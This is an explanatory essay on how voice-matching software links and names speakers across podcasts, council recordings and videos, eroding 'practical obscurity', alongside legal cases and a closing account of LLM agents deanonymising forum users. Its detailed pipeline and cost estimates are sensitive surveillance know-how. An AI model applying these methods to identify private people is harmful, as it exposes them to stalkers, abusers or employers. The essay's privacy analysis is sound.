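# Speaker Identification in Public Audio Archives and the Loss of Practical Obscurity

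## Why did being hard to find protect people in public recordings?

Speaker identification means working out who is talking in a recording from the sound of the voice. Software does this by comparing the unknown voice with recordings of people whose names are already known. Podcasts, online videos, public meetings and speech datasets now contain the voices of millions of people. Most of them had little reason to think a stranger would look for them there, because searching took too much effort. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection a person has when information about them is public but hard to find or compile.

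Suppose a woman called Ruth appears in three recordings. At a city council meeting, she gives her full name and street and objects to a bus depot. On a small podcast, where the host uses only her first name, she talks about the year she stopped drinking. In a video a colleague posted long ago, she complains off camera about their employer. Anyone with the links can play all three. But a stranger who heard the podcast had no way to trace her to the council meeting, and a recruiter who knew her full name could not use it to find the podcast or the video. Only people who already knew her voice could have connected the recordings, and they would have had to come across all three by chance.

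### The rap sheet case

The leading authority on practical obscurity is *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about criminal records that the FBI had gathered in one place. The FBI kept "rap sheets" listing the arrests, charges, convictions and jail terms of more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the sheets of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released information on three of the men after they died but refused to release it for the fourth, Charles.

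The journalists relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records, subject to nine exemptions. One exemption covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without good reason. The journalists' argument looked strong because they asked only for matters of public record, and arrests and convictions are public events. The Court of Appeals thought Charles Medico had very little privacy in a list of them.

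The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stevens, writing for seven of the nine justices, saw a "vast difference" between records that might be found by a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He reasoned that the government would have had no reason to spend money preparing, indexing and maintaining these files if their contents were already freely available. He also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public.

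Stevens also drew on an older case about Air Force cadets. The Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 bulletin boards, mostly without names. The justices still recognised a cadet's privacy interest years later, because colleagues might have forgotten the episode or never worked out whom it concerned. Stevens reasoned that if a cadet could have a privacy interest in what others had forgotten, so could an ordinary citizen with an old conviction. He added that computers now stored information that people would otherwise forget.

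The Court held categorically that when someone requests a private citizen's rap sheet, and it contains no information about how an agency does its job, releasing it is an unwarranted invasion of privacy and courts need not weigh the individual case. Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed with the result but not with the blanket rule. Blackmun asked what would happen if the rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier.

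The decision is of limited direct use to Ruth. It interprets one exemption in one statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressly set aside the questions of whether a person could sue for invasion of privacy or claim a constitutional right. It governs what federal agencies release, so it does not cover a private company that compiles the same facts from open sources.

### Search costs as a form of protection

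In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the law professor Harry Surden (2007) gives the fullest account of why such a barrier might deserve respect even where no statute mentions it. Surden observes that law is only one of the things that stop people from doing what others dislike. Some barriers, such as fences, are built for that purpose, while others are side effects of the state of technology, which Surden calls "latent structural constraints". Surden's example is a social security number in a paper court file. To find it, a searcher had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages. No law against this was needed because hardly anyone did it.

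Surden draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed a right of this kind as a duty on other people to refrain from doing something. Surden argues that if expense or effort makes people refrain as reliably as a legal duty would, the person this protects holds something that works like a right. A technology that removes the expense or effort then has the same effect as repealing a privacy law, but without a vote by the legislature.

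Old audio had a lot of this kind of protection. If a single town's council posts one three-hour meeting a week, it accumulates about 1,560 hours of recordings in ten years. A person listening for 40 hours a week would need nine months to get through them, and would have to recognise the voice when it came.

Surden describes structural constraints as close to binary, in that they almost entirely prevent the conduct until they disappear, when it is suddenly unhindered. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2013) instead describes a continuum, on which effort deters less committed searchers but not determined ones with the right tools. The continuum seems to fit recordings better. A private investigator or an obsessive former partner could always have listened to them. The effort kept out the mildly curious, such as a landlord or a recruiter with ten minutes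 to spare, and there are far more people like that.

It is difficult to call any of this a right, because nobody decided that Ruth should be hard to find and only bad software made her so. Surden accepts that whether a given search violates privacy is a question of policy, but denies that the lack of a law shows a decision to leave people unprotected, because legislators seldom forbid what is already impractical. That seems right, and it makes "there was never a law against it" a poor argument for allowing voice search, but it leaves open whether there should be a law now. Surden also concedes that these barriers are crude and block harmless or useful conduct along with the harmful kind. The nine months of listening, for example, would have stopped a local historian as well as a stalker.

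Courts have sometimes taken into account that records have become easier to find. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that defendants in ongoing criminal cases had no privacy interest in their booking photographs. It overruled that decision by nine votes to seven in *Detroit Free Press v. Dep't of Justice* (2016), largely because the photographs had become so easy to find. They used to appear in a newspaper and then, for practical purposes, vanish. By 2016 a casual internet search could bring up a picture that had once required a trip to the library's microfiche.

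### What changes when the record is sound

Online, distance is no obstacle, and for that reason Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, find the older idea of practical obscurity, with its courthouses and county archives, of little help. They offer a definition for the internet instead. Information is obscure if it lacks one or more of four things that people need in order to discover or understand it:

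- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something ties the content to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider has enough context to make sense of it.

They treat obscurity as a matter of degree and decline to give the factors fixed weights. They consider an invitation-only blog that search engines don't index almost completely obscure, and an open Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photo only slightly obscure.

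Hartzog and Stutzman ask whether a website that introduces searchable facial recognition has broken a promise to users who uploaded their photos when nobody could search them. This is the closest they come to discussing voices, so applying the four factors to sound takes a little inference.

All three recordings were open, so access controls gave Ruth no protection, but the other factors gave her a good deal. Search engines worked on text, so they could find a recording only through its title, its description or what someone had written about it, and these would rarely mention a two-minute comment in a three-hour meeting. Two of the recordings had no surname in them. Listeners also lacked context, like the restaurant eavesdropper Hartzog and Stutzman use to illustrate clarity. Someone who heard her mention "the depot business" on the podcast would not know which town she meant.

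Transcription removes the first of these barriers by making recordings searchable. Once software has transcribed the council meeting, a search for Ruth's full name can lead to the minute when she spoke. A search for an unusual phrase might lead to the podcast. But transcription does not link the recordings, because her surname occurs in only one of them and the transcripts do not preserve her voice, which is what the recordings have in common.

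Voice matching removes the barrier of identification because it can link recordings that have no words in common. A commercial voice-search service or one person with a laptop can take a few sentences from the podcast and look for the same voice elsewhere. If the search reaches the council meeting, where Ruth states her name, that name now attaches to the podcast and the old video too. The barrier of clarity also falls, since the meeting explains which depot she meant. Transcription was a fairly small threat to a person who was careful never to give her name. Voice matching defeats that precaution, and she cannot go back and take a different one in a recording she made ten years ago.

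### The case for openness

The journalists who lost in 1989 have never accepted the reasoning, and some of their complaints are good. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in the Reporters Committee's magazine, The News Media & The Law, describes the twenty years that followed. Requesters who want a record that names a living person now have to show that it would reveal something about the government's conduct, which is hard to do before seeing the record. The Associated Press failed to show this when it sought John Walker Lindh's clemency petition. In another case, an appeals court refused a man documents he had already obtained through an earlier request, reasoning that they had since become obscure.

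That last result shows a flaw in the doctrine. If having to ask for a record proves that it is obscure, and obscurity is a reason to refuse, then almost any request about a named person creates a reason to refuse it. The News Media & The Law also disputes the premise that arrest records reveal nothing about government. Arrests that never lead to prosecution are evidence of how officials decide which cases to drop.

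Obscurity can also help powerful people. The booking photographs in the Sixth Circuit case showed four police officers charged with bribery and drug conspiracy. The worry is greater with recordings, because public bodies hold open meetings so that people can hear what happens in them. A reporter may want to find every time a property developer addressed the council over ten years, including times when the clerk did not catch the name.

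A compilation contains information that no single record held. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the power of compilations to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". In Ruth's case, the council recording includes her surname and street but nothing about alcohol, while the podcast mentions her drinking but not her surname. Nobody could have learned from either recording alone that a particular woman on a particular street used to drink heavily. Someone has to match the voices to produce that fact, so it was not public all along.

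A compilation can therefore reveal new information, but that does not necessarily mean the information should stay hidden. A list of a mayor's contradictory promises is also a compilation, and a useful one. Whether the information should stay hidden depends on the person's role and how the result is used. Judge Starr, who had sided with the FBI in the Court of Appeals, distinguished an anonymous next-door neighbour from a holder of high office. The Air Force case suggests also asking whether the use requires identifying people. The law students who brought it were studying how the Academy disciplined cadets, and they could do that with the names removed. Similarly, reporters and residents using a council archive often need only the words and the officials' names, which transcription and the agenda can usually supply. They seldom need to know where else a private speaker's voice appears, though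 there will be exceptions, such as the unnamed developer.

It is also unclear whether obscurity mainly benefits the powerful. *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026) discusses victims of domestic abuse, whose safety depends on keeping an address or workplace from one particular person. They lose that protection when data brokers sell the details for a few dollars. The Sixth Circuit noted that an industry now exists to push unwelcome material down to the third or fourth page of search results. People who can afford that service have less need of the free protection everyone had when information was hard to find.

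A compromise is to leave the recording online but restrict how people can search for it. Hartzog and Stutzman propose that courts might order obscurity instead of removal. Europe's top court did something close to this for name searches in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, as Hoffman, Bruening and Carter describe in *The Right to Obscurity* (2016).

### The basic tasks

*Speaker verification*, one of several kinds of voice matching, checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Someone who already suspects that the podcast guest is the woman from the council meeting needs only this check.

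A stranger with no suspect needs *open-set speaker identification*, which means searching for an unknown voice among many known ones when the right person may not be among them. The known voices are the *gallery*, and adding a known person's voice sample to it is *enrolment*. A stranger can enrol Ruth without her participation or knowledge, using two minutes of council audio with her name attached. People do something similar from memory when they recognise a voice on the radio, but their gallery is small. Hartzog and Stutzman cite an estimate by the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar that a person can recognise about 2,000 others.

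*Diarization* divides a recording by speaker without identifying the speakers. On a council recording, it usually has to come before identification, because the recording that includes Ruth's two minutes also includes the chair, the clerk and everyone else who came to talk about the depot.

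## How does software find the same voice in different recordings?

Voice search software converts each person's speech into a *speaker embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers that comes out similar for different recordings of the same person, and then compares the lists. Comparing raw sound works badly because one person saying the same sentence twice produces two different waveforms.

*Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (Loweimi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 12,594 BBC videos from Northern Ireland, dating from 1948 to 1979. Journalists had written a sentence or two about each video, but the people they named did not always speak in it. The software divides each video by speaker, computes an embedding for each speaker and compares it with an embedding from a clip of the target speaker. It then ranks the videos by their best-matching speaker.

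### Separating the speakers

The software first runs speech detection, which marks where someone is talking and drops the silence, music and applause. Diarization then divides what remains by speaker. Pyannote, a widely used open-source program, cuts a recording into overlapping chunks, finds the stretches where each person talks, computes an embedding for each stretch and groups the stretches with similar embeddings. In the council recording, the program might label Ruth "speaker 14". End-to-end systems use one neural network for the whole process.

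*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared the leading systems on 196.6 hours of speech in five languages. The error in this table is the share of speaking time that a system missed, falsely detected or assigned to the wrong speaker.

| System | Type | Speed on one graphics card | Error with five or more speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyannote 3.1 | open source, modular | 45 times real time | 10.6% |
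| pyannoteAI | commercial cloud service | no figure | 6.6% |
| Sortformer v2 | open, end-to-end | 214 times real time | 22.7% |
| DiariZen | open source, hybrid | 20 times real time | 7.1% |

Sortformer is fast but can handle at most four speakers, and most council meetings have more. *Sommelier* (2026) reports that Sortformer beat pyannote 3.1 on VoxConverse, a collection of YouTube recordings. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found the opposite on crowded recordings from the same collection. Given the four-speaker limit, their result seems the better guide to a meeting like Ruth's. Pyannote has since released a newer version, community-1, which *An Investigation Into Various Approaches For Bengali Long-Form Speech Transcription* (2026) chose over both Sortformer and DiariZen. Companies also sell diarization as a service, and *SDBench* (2025) tested products from Amazon, Deepgram and Picovoice.

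Mistakes at this stage make later matching less accurate. If the software labels part of the chair's reply "speaker 14", the embedding for that label blends Ruth's voice with the chair's and will match both of them less well.

### From speech to a list of numbers

The software next cuts Ruth's speech into frames. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which each frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, the software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, roughly in line with human hearing. One second of speech becomes about 100 rows of 80 numbers, and Ruth's two minutes become about 960,000 numbers. Subtracting each band's average removes some of the microphone's constant effect on the sound.

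These numbers go into the encoder, a neural network whose layers combine neighbouring frames. In the x-vector, an influential early design, each output of the frame layers depends on 15 frames, or about a sixth of a second of sound. At this point a long speech still produces more outputs than a short one.

Pooling over time removes that difference in length. The simplest method takes the mean and standard deviation of each output channel across all frames, so a five-second remark and a two-minute speech give the same number of values. Averaging also discards the order of the sounds, which helps the result depend more on who is speaking than on what they say.

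Some frames are more useful than others. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, therefore had the network compute a weight for every frame, and a separate set of weights for every channel. The weighted mean for channel c is

μ_c = Σ_t α_t,c · h_t,c

where h_t,c is the channel's output at time t and α_t,c is its weight, with the weights for each channel adding up to one. A channel that responds to vowels can then draw on different moments from a channel that responds to consonants.

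A final layer compresses the pooled values into the embedding. ECAPA-TDNN produces 192 numbers, and the encoder in *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) produces 256. A single number does not usually correspond to a recognizable trait such as pitch or accent.

Very short clips give the software little speech to average. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) cut speech to 0.7 seconds, and every encoder it tested performed worse. For the same reason, combining everything a person says in a recording helps. Loweimi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each speaker's segments, giving longer segments more weight. This put a correct video at the top of the list in 74.6% of searches, compared with 70.9% when every segment counted equally. Averaging also reduced the number of embeddings to search from 124,266 for segments to 20,299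 for speakers.

### Training the encoder

Engineers train the encoder to name the speaker in each clip of a large labeled set, without specifying which features of a voice matter. A common dataset is VoxCeleb2, whose training portion contains about 1.1 million YouTube clips of 5,994 people.

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. During training, the network has an extra final layer that stores one reference arrow for each training speaker. The training software measures the angle between a clip's arrow and every reference arrow, and adjusts the whole network so that the angle to the correct speaker's arrow shrinks and the other angles grow.

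The ordinary version of this method, softmax loss, mainly rewards getting the name right. Once a clip is safely closer to the right speaker than to anyone else, there is little pressure to move it closer still. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Margin Matters*, tested losses that demand a gap. The one that did best in their main test, and is now standard, is the *additive angular margin loss*. For a single clip it is

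L = −log [ A / (A + B) ]

A = e^(s · cos(θ_y + m))

B = Σ_j≠y e^(s · cos θ_j)

Here θ_y is the angle between the clip and its true speaker y, and θ_j is the angle between the clip and another training speaker j. The margin m is added to θ_y, so the clip is treated as further from its true speaker than it is. The scale s controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is low only if the true speaker is still the closest match after the margin is added. Training averages the loss over many clips.

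Suppose there are only two training speakers, and a clip lies 40 degrees from the correct speaker and 60 degrees from the other. Desplanques and colleagues used a scale of 30 and a margin of 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. Without the margin, the loss is about 0.0003, so the clip hardly affects training. With the margin, the software treats the 40 degrees as 51.5, and the loss is about 0.025, roughly 70 times higher. Training therefore keeps moving the clip towards its own speaker and away from the other. In Xiang and colleagues' main test, the margin cut the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate) by about 30%.

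The software can work on Ruth even though she is not one of the 5,994 people in the training data. After training, engineers discard the layer of reference arrows and keep only the part that produces embeddings. To separate thousands of people across a million clips, that part has to pick up properties that differ between voices in general, such as the resonances of the throat and mouth, and Ruth's voice has those properties too. Her arrow points in a direction that belongs to no training speaker, and the arrows for her other recordings should point in nearly the same direction. The margin helps because tight, well-separated groups leave more room for new speakers.

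This argument does not guarantee that the software will recognize new voices, so researchers test it on people who were not in the training data. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) trains on VoxCeleb2 and tests on VoxCeleb1, a separate set of speakers, as is usual. The TidyVoice 2026 competition is stricter and tests 2,200 speakers in 38 languages absent from its training data. Training on a wider range of voices helps. In *VoxBlink2* (2024), Lin, Cheng and colleagues pre-trained encoders on more and more people, up to about 110,000, and errors on new speakers fell, especially for larger models.

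An encoder also has to ignore the recording conditions. Ruth's voice was recorded by a council microphone in one clip and compressed for a podcast in another, and a badly trained encoder might group clips by microphone. Engineers therefore train it on copies of each clip with added noise, echo or compression. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) simulated MP3 files, telephone lines and other channels, and also used more varied speech and longer training clips. Across 26 kinds of degraded audio, the equal error rate fell from 7.21% to 1.99%. They also degraded the test audio artificially, so real telephone recordings could be harder.

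### Scoring a pair of voices

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher number means the two lists are more alike.

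Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the podcast guest's embedding is (1, 2, 2) and Ruth's from the council meeting is (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each arrow has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. If the clerk's embedding is (2, −2, 1), the sum for the guest and the clerk is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change these similarities, because they depend only on the arrows' directions.

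A raw score can mislead because some recordings resemble almost everything. *Score normalisation* corrects for this by also comparing each recording with recordings of other speakers. Suppose the podcast and the council clip score 0.60. If the podcast averages 0.20 against other speakers, with a standard deviation of 0.10, then 0.60 is four standard deviations above average and stands out. If it averages 0.40 with the same standard deviation, perhaps because of background noise, then 0.60 is only two standard deviations above average. The common "adaptive" version uses only the speakers most similar to each recording and combines the results for the two recordings.

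*Calibration* corrects for the quality of the evidence. Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023), in *VoxWatch*, used the formula

g(s) = w₀s + w₁q₁ + … + w_K q_K + b

in which s is the cosine score, each q is a quality measure such as the level of background noise, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. Calibration improved searches at every gallery size they compared. Score normalisation was less dependable. It helped the weakest of their three encoders but made the two stronger ones worse over much of the range, although earlier research had found a clear benefit.

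In the last step of open-set identification, the software takes the highest-scoring voice in the gallery and accepts it as a match only if its score is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on the encoder. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) used thresholds of 0.4752 with ECAPA-TDNN and 0.6131 with ReDimNet2, each set to let through 2% of impostors. A score of 0.55 would therefore be a match with ECAPA-TDNN but not with ReDimNet2, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. Voices also change over time. With ReDimNet2, the share of genuine recordings that fell below the threshold rose from 5.19% to 12.96% as the speakers' original samples aged.

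A searcher who is willing to listen to the results does not need a threshold. The BBC search returns a ranked list, and its user can play the top ten videos and judge by ear. A private individual looking for one person would probably work this way, so a cautious threshold offers little protection if the service also shows the results below it.

### Linking voices that have no names

The searches described so far start with a clip of one person. Software can also compare all the voices in an archive with one another and group those that seem to belong to the same speaker, without anyone first choosing a person to search for.

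Yılmaz, Derinel and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Speaker Diarization of Radio Broadcast Archives*, looked for recurring voices in 6,494 tapes from a regional broadcaster in the Netherlands, about 3,000 hours of speech recorded between 1950 and 2016. They diarized each tape separately, which produced 45,288 unnamed voices, many of which belonged to the same presenters. Comparing every pair of voices takes about a billion comparisons. The software then merged similar voices into larger and larger groups, measuring how alike two groups were by their least similar members. This stops a chain of near matches from joining people who sound nothing alike.

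The researchers also added speech from 187 people whose identities they knew. When a group included speech from one of these people, the software gave that person's name to every recording in the group. The software linked recordings somewhat less accurately across the whole archive than across a sample of 82 tapes.

Ruth's three recordings could be in one such group for years before anyone attached her name to it, and the name could come from a recording she made after the first three were grouped.

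### From a celebrity search to a large archive

Large voice searches were already fast in 2018. For *Who Do I Sound Like?*, Vestman, Soomro and colleagues (2018) built a web page that recorded a visitor's voice and played YouTube videos of the celebrities with the most similar voices. About 150 people tried it at a public science event that September. Many were children, who were hard to match because few of the celebrities were children.

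The gallery held 903,498 clips of 7,363 celebrities. The system used i-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding that doesn't rely on a neural network. It started with a statistical model of speech in general, measured how the visitor's speech differed from that model, and compressed the resulting 61,440 numbers to 800. The server then scored the visitor against every stored clip. This took 665 milliseconds per request, and the visitor waited about 2.5 seconds in all. With new clips of six public figures who were in the gallery, the system ranked the right person first 93% of the time. The researchers chose celebrities because they wanted a friendly way to show their work to the public, and people enjoy hearing that they sound like someone famous. The method would have worked just as well with recordings of people who had spoken at a council meeting.

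Neural encoders have since replaced i-vectors. In the BBC search, the x-vector ranked a correct video first for 73% of queries and ECAPA-TDNN for 86%, excluding queries in which the named person never spoke. ECAPA-TDNN is still in use in 2026, alongside newer designs such as ReDimNet2. *Kiwano* (2026), an open-source toolkit, includes ReDimNet and a 200-layer network among its encoders. Some developers start instead from a large general-purpose speech model. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports that one such model, w2v-BERT 2.0, was trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio in 143 languages.

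Good results do not require the largest models. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov's biggest encoder has 12.3 million adjustable numbers, which would take up about 50 MB, and it performs nearly as well as a w2v-BERT system 48 times its size. Using an encoder also takes little skill. *ESPnet-SPK* (Jung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to load a ready-made one and compute an embedding in under ten lines of code.

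Storage is a minor obstacle. An embedding of 256 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 1,024 bytes. An index of 41 million podcast episodes with three voices in each would hold 123 million embeddings. These would take about 126 GB, which would fit on a phone with large storage capacity.

Comparing a new voice with all 123 million is possible on a powerful server but wasteful if many people are searching. *Approximate nearest-neighbour search* finds the closest embeddings, or most of them, without checking every one. *The Faiss library* (2024) describes a popular open-source tool that does this mainly by skipping most of the collection and compressing the embeddings. Users have built indexes of around a trillion entries with it.

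To skip most of the voices, the software sorts the embeddings into groups in advance and stores the centre of each group. It compares a query with the centres first, then scans only the groups whose centres are nearest, a method that *NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (2024) describes for document search. With 10,000 equal groups, each would hold 12,300 of the 123 million voices. Checking the 10,000 centres and then the 20 nearest groups takes 256,000 comparisons, about 480 times fewer than a full search. However, the search will occasionally miss a match. If Ruth's council embedding falls just inside a group that the software skips, the search will not find her, however good the match.

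Compression replaces exact numbers with rough ones. Storing each number in one byte would shrink the podcast index to about 32 GB but lose some accuracy.

Large galleries have another weakness, which Borodin and colleagues call "hubness". A few embeddings lie close to many others, so they keep appearing in the results for unrelated people. Borodin and colleagues reduced the problem by re-ordering the results. They moved a candidate up if the query was among the candidate's own nearest neighbours or if the two had neighbours in common, and down if the candidate appeared in too many lists. On a difficult set of YouTube speech, this raised the share of correct results near the top from 74% to 77%, a modest gain that required no new recordings or retraining.

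### The cost of building an index

Computing the embeddings costs far more than storing them, because software has to process every hour of audio at least once. Assuming the average podcast episode lasts 45 minutes, 41 million episodes contain about 31 million hours.

The speeds in the diarization table give a rough estimate of the computing time. Sortformer v2 would need about 143,000 hours on one graphics card, and pyannote about 683,000. Borodin and colleagues ran their encoder at 59 to 231 times real time, depending on the software and numerical precision. At those speeds, the encoder would add 133,000 to 520,000 hours. The total is about 280,000 to 1.2 million card-hours, or 12 to 50 days with a thousand cards.

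Assuming also that a card rents for 50 cents an hour, the computation would cost between about $140,000 and $600,000, while a disk for the finished index costs perhaps $20. The estimate leaves out downloading and decoding the audio, and it counts some work twice because pyannote already computes embeddings. The low end relies on a diarizer that cannot handle more than four speakers. Even so, a company could easily afford an index on this scale, though most individuals could not.

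One graphics card would take between 14 hours and two and a half days to process ten years of a single town's weekly council meetings. A person would need nine months to listen to the same 1,560 hours. The owner of the index would have to repeat the processing only after switching to a new encoder, because embeddings from different encoders cannot be compared. Each later search of the same meetings needs only a short clip of the voice being sought and a few seconds of computing.

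## How does a matched voice acquire a name?

A voice match shows only that two recordings share a speaker. If a search links Ruth's podcast to the old workplace video, the searcher learns that the same woman is in both, but she is still "speaker 2" in one file and "speaker 3" in the other. Her name has to come from somewhere else, such as the text published with a recording, a spoken introduction, or a face on screen. One such source is enough to identify her in all the linked recordings.

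### Names in episode descriptions

When a podcast interviews someone, the title or description usually names them. But descriptions also name people who never speak, such as the author of a book being discussed. In *Weakly-Supervised Speaker Presence Detection on Podcast Episodes*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Hollmann (2018) tried to tell the two cases apart automatically. The aim was a directory where listeners could find every interview with a person, much as they can look up an actor's films. Nobody could collect voice samples by hand for tens of thousands of guests, so the method had to work without enrolling anyone.

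It relies on repetition. The software gathers all the episodes whose descriptions mention a particular person. If one voice turns up in many of them, it is probably hers, since other guests have little reason to appear in more than one. To check a single episode, the software takes each voice in it, counts how many of the other episodes contain a similar voice, and keeps the highest count. Dividing by the number of other episodes gives

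recognition rate = N_max / N_other

Suppose the descriptions of five episodes mention a novelist, and she speaks in three of those episodes. When the software checks one of her interviews, it finds her voice in two of the other four episodes, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5. When it checks an episode that only discusses her book, no voice recurs in the other four, so the rate is 0. A simple statistical model then converts each rate into a probability that she is speaking in that episode.

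A voice can recur in episodes that mention a name without belonging to the named person. If a podcast thanks the same sponsor by name every week, the host's voice appears in every episode that mentions the sponsor. A novelist's co-author might give all the same interviews as the novelist. The count therefore excludes other episodes of the same podcast and episodes that share a second named person.

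Hollmann tested the model on 777 mentions of 17 people, none of whom had been used to build it. It correctly classified 85.1% of the mentions, compared with 52.6% for always guessing "not speaking". Of the mentions it marked as appearances, 87.7% were correct, and it found 79.6% of all appearances. It did worst on people whom podcasters often discuss but seldom interview, which probably includes most heads of state.

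A version built today should do better, because the thesis used a 2018 encoder with an equal error rate of 8.79% on one of the VoxCeleb test sets, and encoders have improved a great deal since. But a better encoder can't help when there is nothing to compare a voice with. In Hollmann's data, 61% of the people had only one mention and 93% had fewer than ten. The test covered only the roughly 39,000 people with at least 20. The method can therefore name people who give a lot of interviews, but not Ruth, who gave one and used only her first name.

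### Spoken introductions

Hosts and guests often give their names in the first minute or two. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024), in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, used this to look for hosts and guests in 1.1 million English-language episodes from May and June 2020. They transcribed the episodes and used software to extract every full name from the descriptions and the first 350 words of speech. A language model, trained on names that paid annotators had labelled by hand, then used the surrounding words to classify each name as host, guest or neither. It classified 88% of the names in a held-out test correctly. The software found at least one host or guest in 49% of episodes.

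The name still has to be matched to a voice. Litterer and colleagues had also diarized 370,000 of the episodes, and in those they gave the host's name to the first voice that says it. This makes sense for hosts, who tend to open with "I'm your host". It would fail for guests, because the host usually says the guest's name first. However, 39% of the diarized episodes had just two main speakers. Once software has identified the host in one of these, it could give the guest's name to the other voice.

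Ruth's council meeting would need a different rule, because if the chair calls her to the microphone by name, the first voice to say "Ruth" is the chair's. The software would have to look for the voice that says "my name is", or for whoever speaks next after the chair calls a name. Given a transcript with speaker labels, a modern language model could probably work out which speaker is Ruth without such a rule.

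Names also introduce errors. The collection lists the actor Ryan Reynolds as a podcast host because he appears in a common advertisement. Different people can also have the same name, so Litterer and colleagues dropped the more common half of the names when they mapped which podcasts shared guests. Voice matching could reduce this problem, because two guests called John Smith will usually have different voices. It could also link recordings of a woman who changed her surname, since she will have the same voice under both names.

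A voice match could identify hosts who give only a first name, although the researchers write that these hosts "remain effectively anonymous" in the collection. For example, a host might use only a first name for 200 episodes and then appear once on someone else's show, with a full name in the description. Matching the voice across the two shows would link that name to all 200 episodes.

### Faces, and names that spread

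In a video, a searcher can name a voice by first identifying the speaker's face, using facial recognition or a captioned photograph. The audio of that person talking then becomes a named voice sample. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Man Behind the Sound* to collect speech by characters in television dramas. They used face recognition to find each character's scenes, then checked the timestamps by hand before extracting the audio. Some check like this is necessary because the person on screen may only be listening.

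Ruth is off camera in her colleague's video, so her face can't identify her there. But suppose her employer has also posted a talk in which she faces the camera and a caption gives her name. A searcher can then compare her named voice in that talk with the voice on the podcast.

Once a voice has been named in one recording, matching software can copy the name to other recordings of that voice, as it did in the Dutch radio archive. Mistakes spread in the same way. If software wrongly gives a guest's name to the host of a weekly show, it may then attribute hundreds of episodes to the guest. Someone who looks up the guest could easily take those hundreds of matching labels as strong evidence, although they all come from one error. The operator of an index could guard against this by recording where each name came from and requiring a second, independent source before copying it. That would slow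 indexing and leave more voices unnamed, so a company selling searches has some reason not to do it.

### Working out a name from what someone says

Even if nobody says or writes the speaker's name, a recording can contain enough facts to identify her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studies the equivalent problem for written accounts and argues that language models have removed the practical obscurity that used to protect people who post under pseudonyms.

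One experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised what each person had posted, removed names, account handles and links, and gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Processing each profile cost between $1 and $4.

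The researchers also built a separate system for searching large collections of profiles, which has four stages:

- extract: a language model pulls out facts that might identify the writer, such as interests, background and writing style;
- search: the system converts these into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles, much as a voice index finds similar voices;
- reason: a language model compares the shortlisted profiles in detail and picks the most likely one;
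- calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, so that it can hold back the weak ones.

When set to be right 99% of the time, this system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. Without the reasoning stage it linked 4.4%, and an older method without language models linked 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reasoning stage, in which the system closely reads a shortlist, a task that used to require a human investigator.

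Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably post more freely about their work. The researchers expect fewer correct answers on real targets but see no reason to expect more wrong ones. Even if they are right, a larger share of the answers would be wrong. If the agent had correctly identified only 50 of the 338 people and still made 25 mistakes, a third of its answers would have been wrong instead of a tenth.

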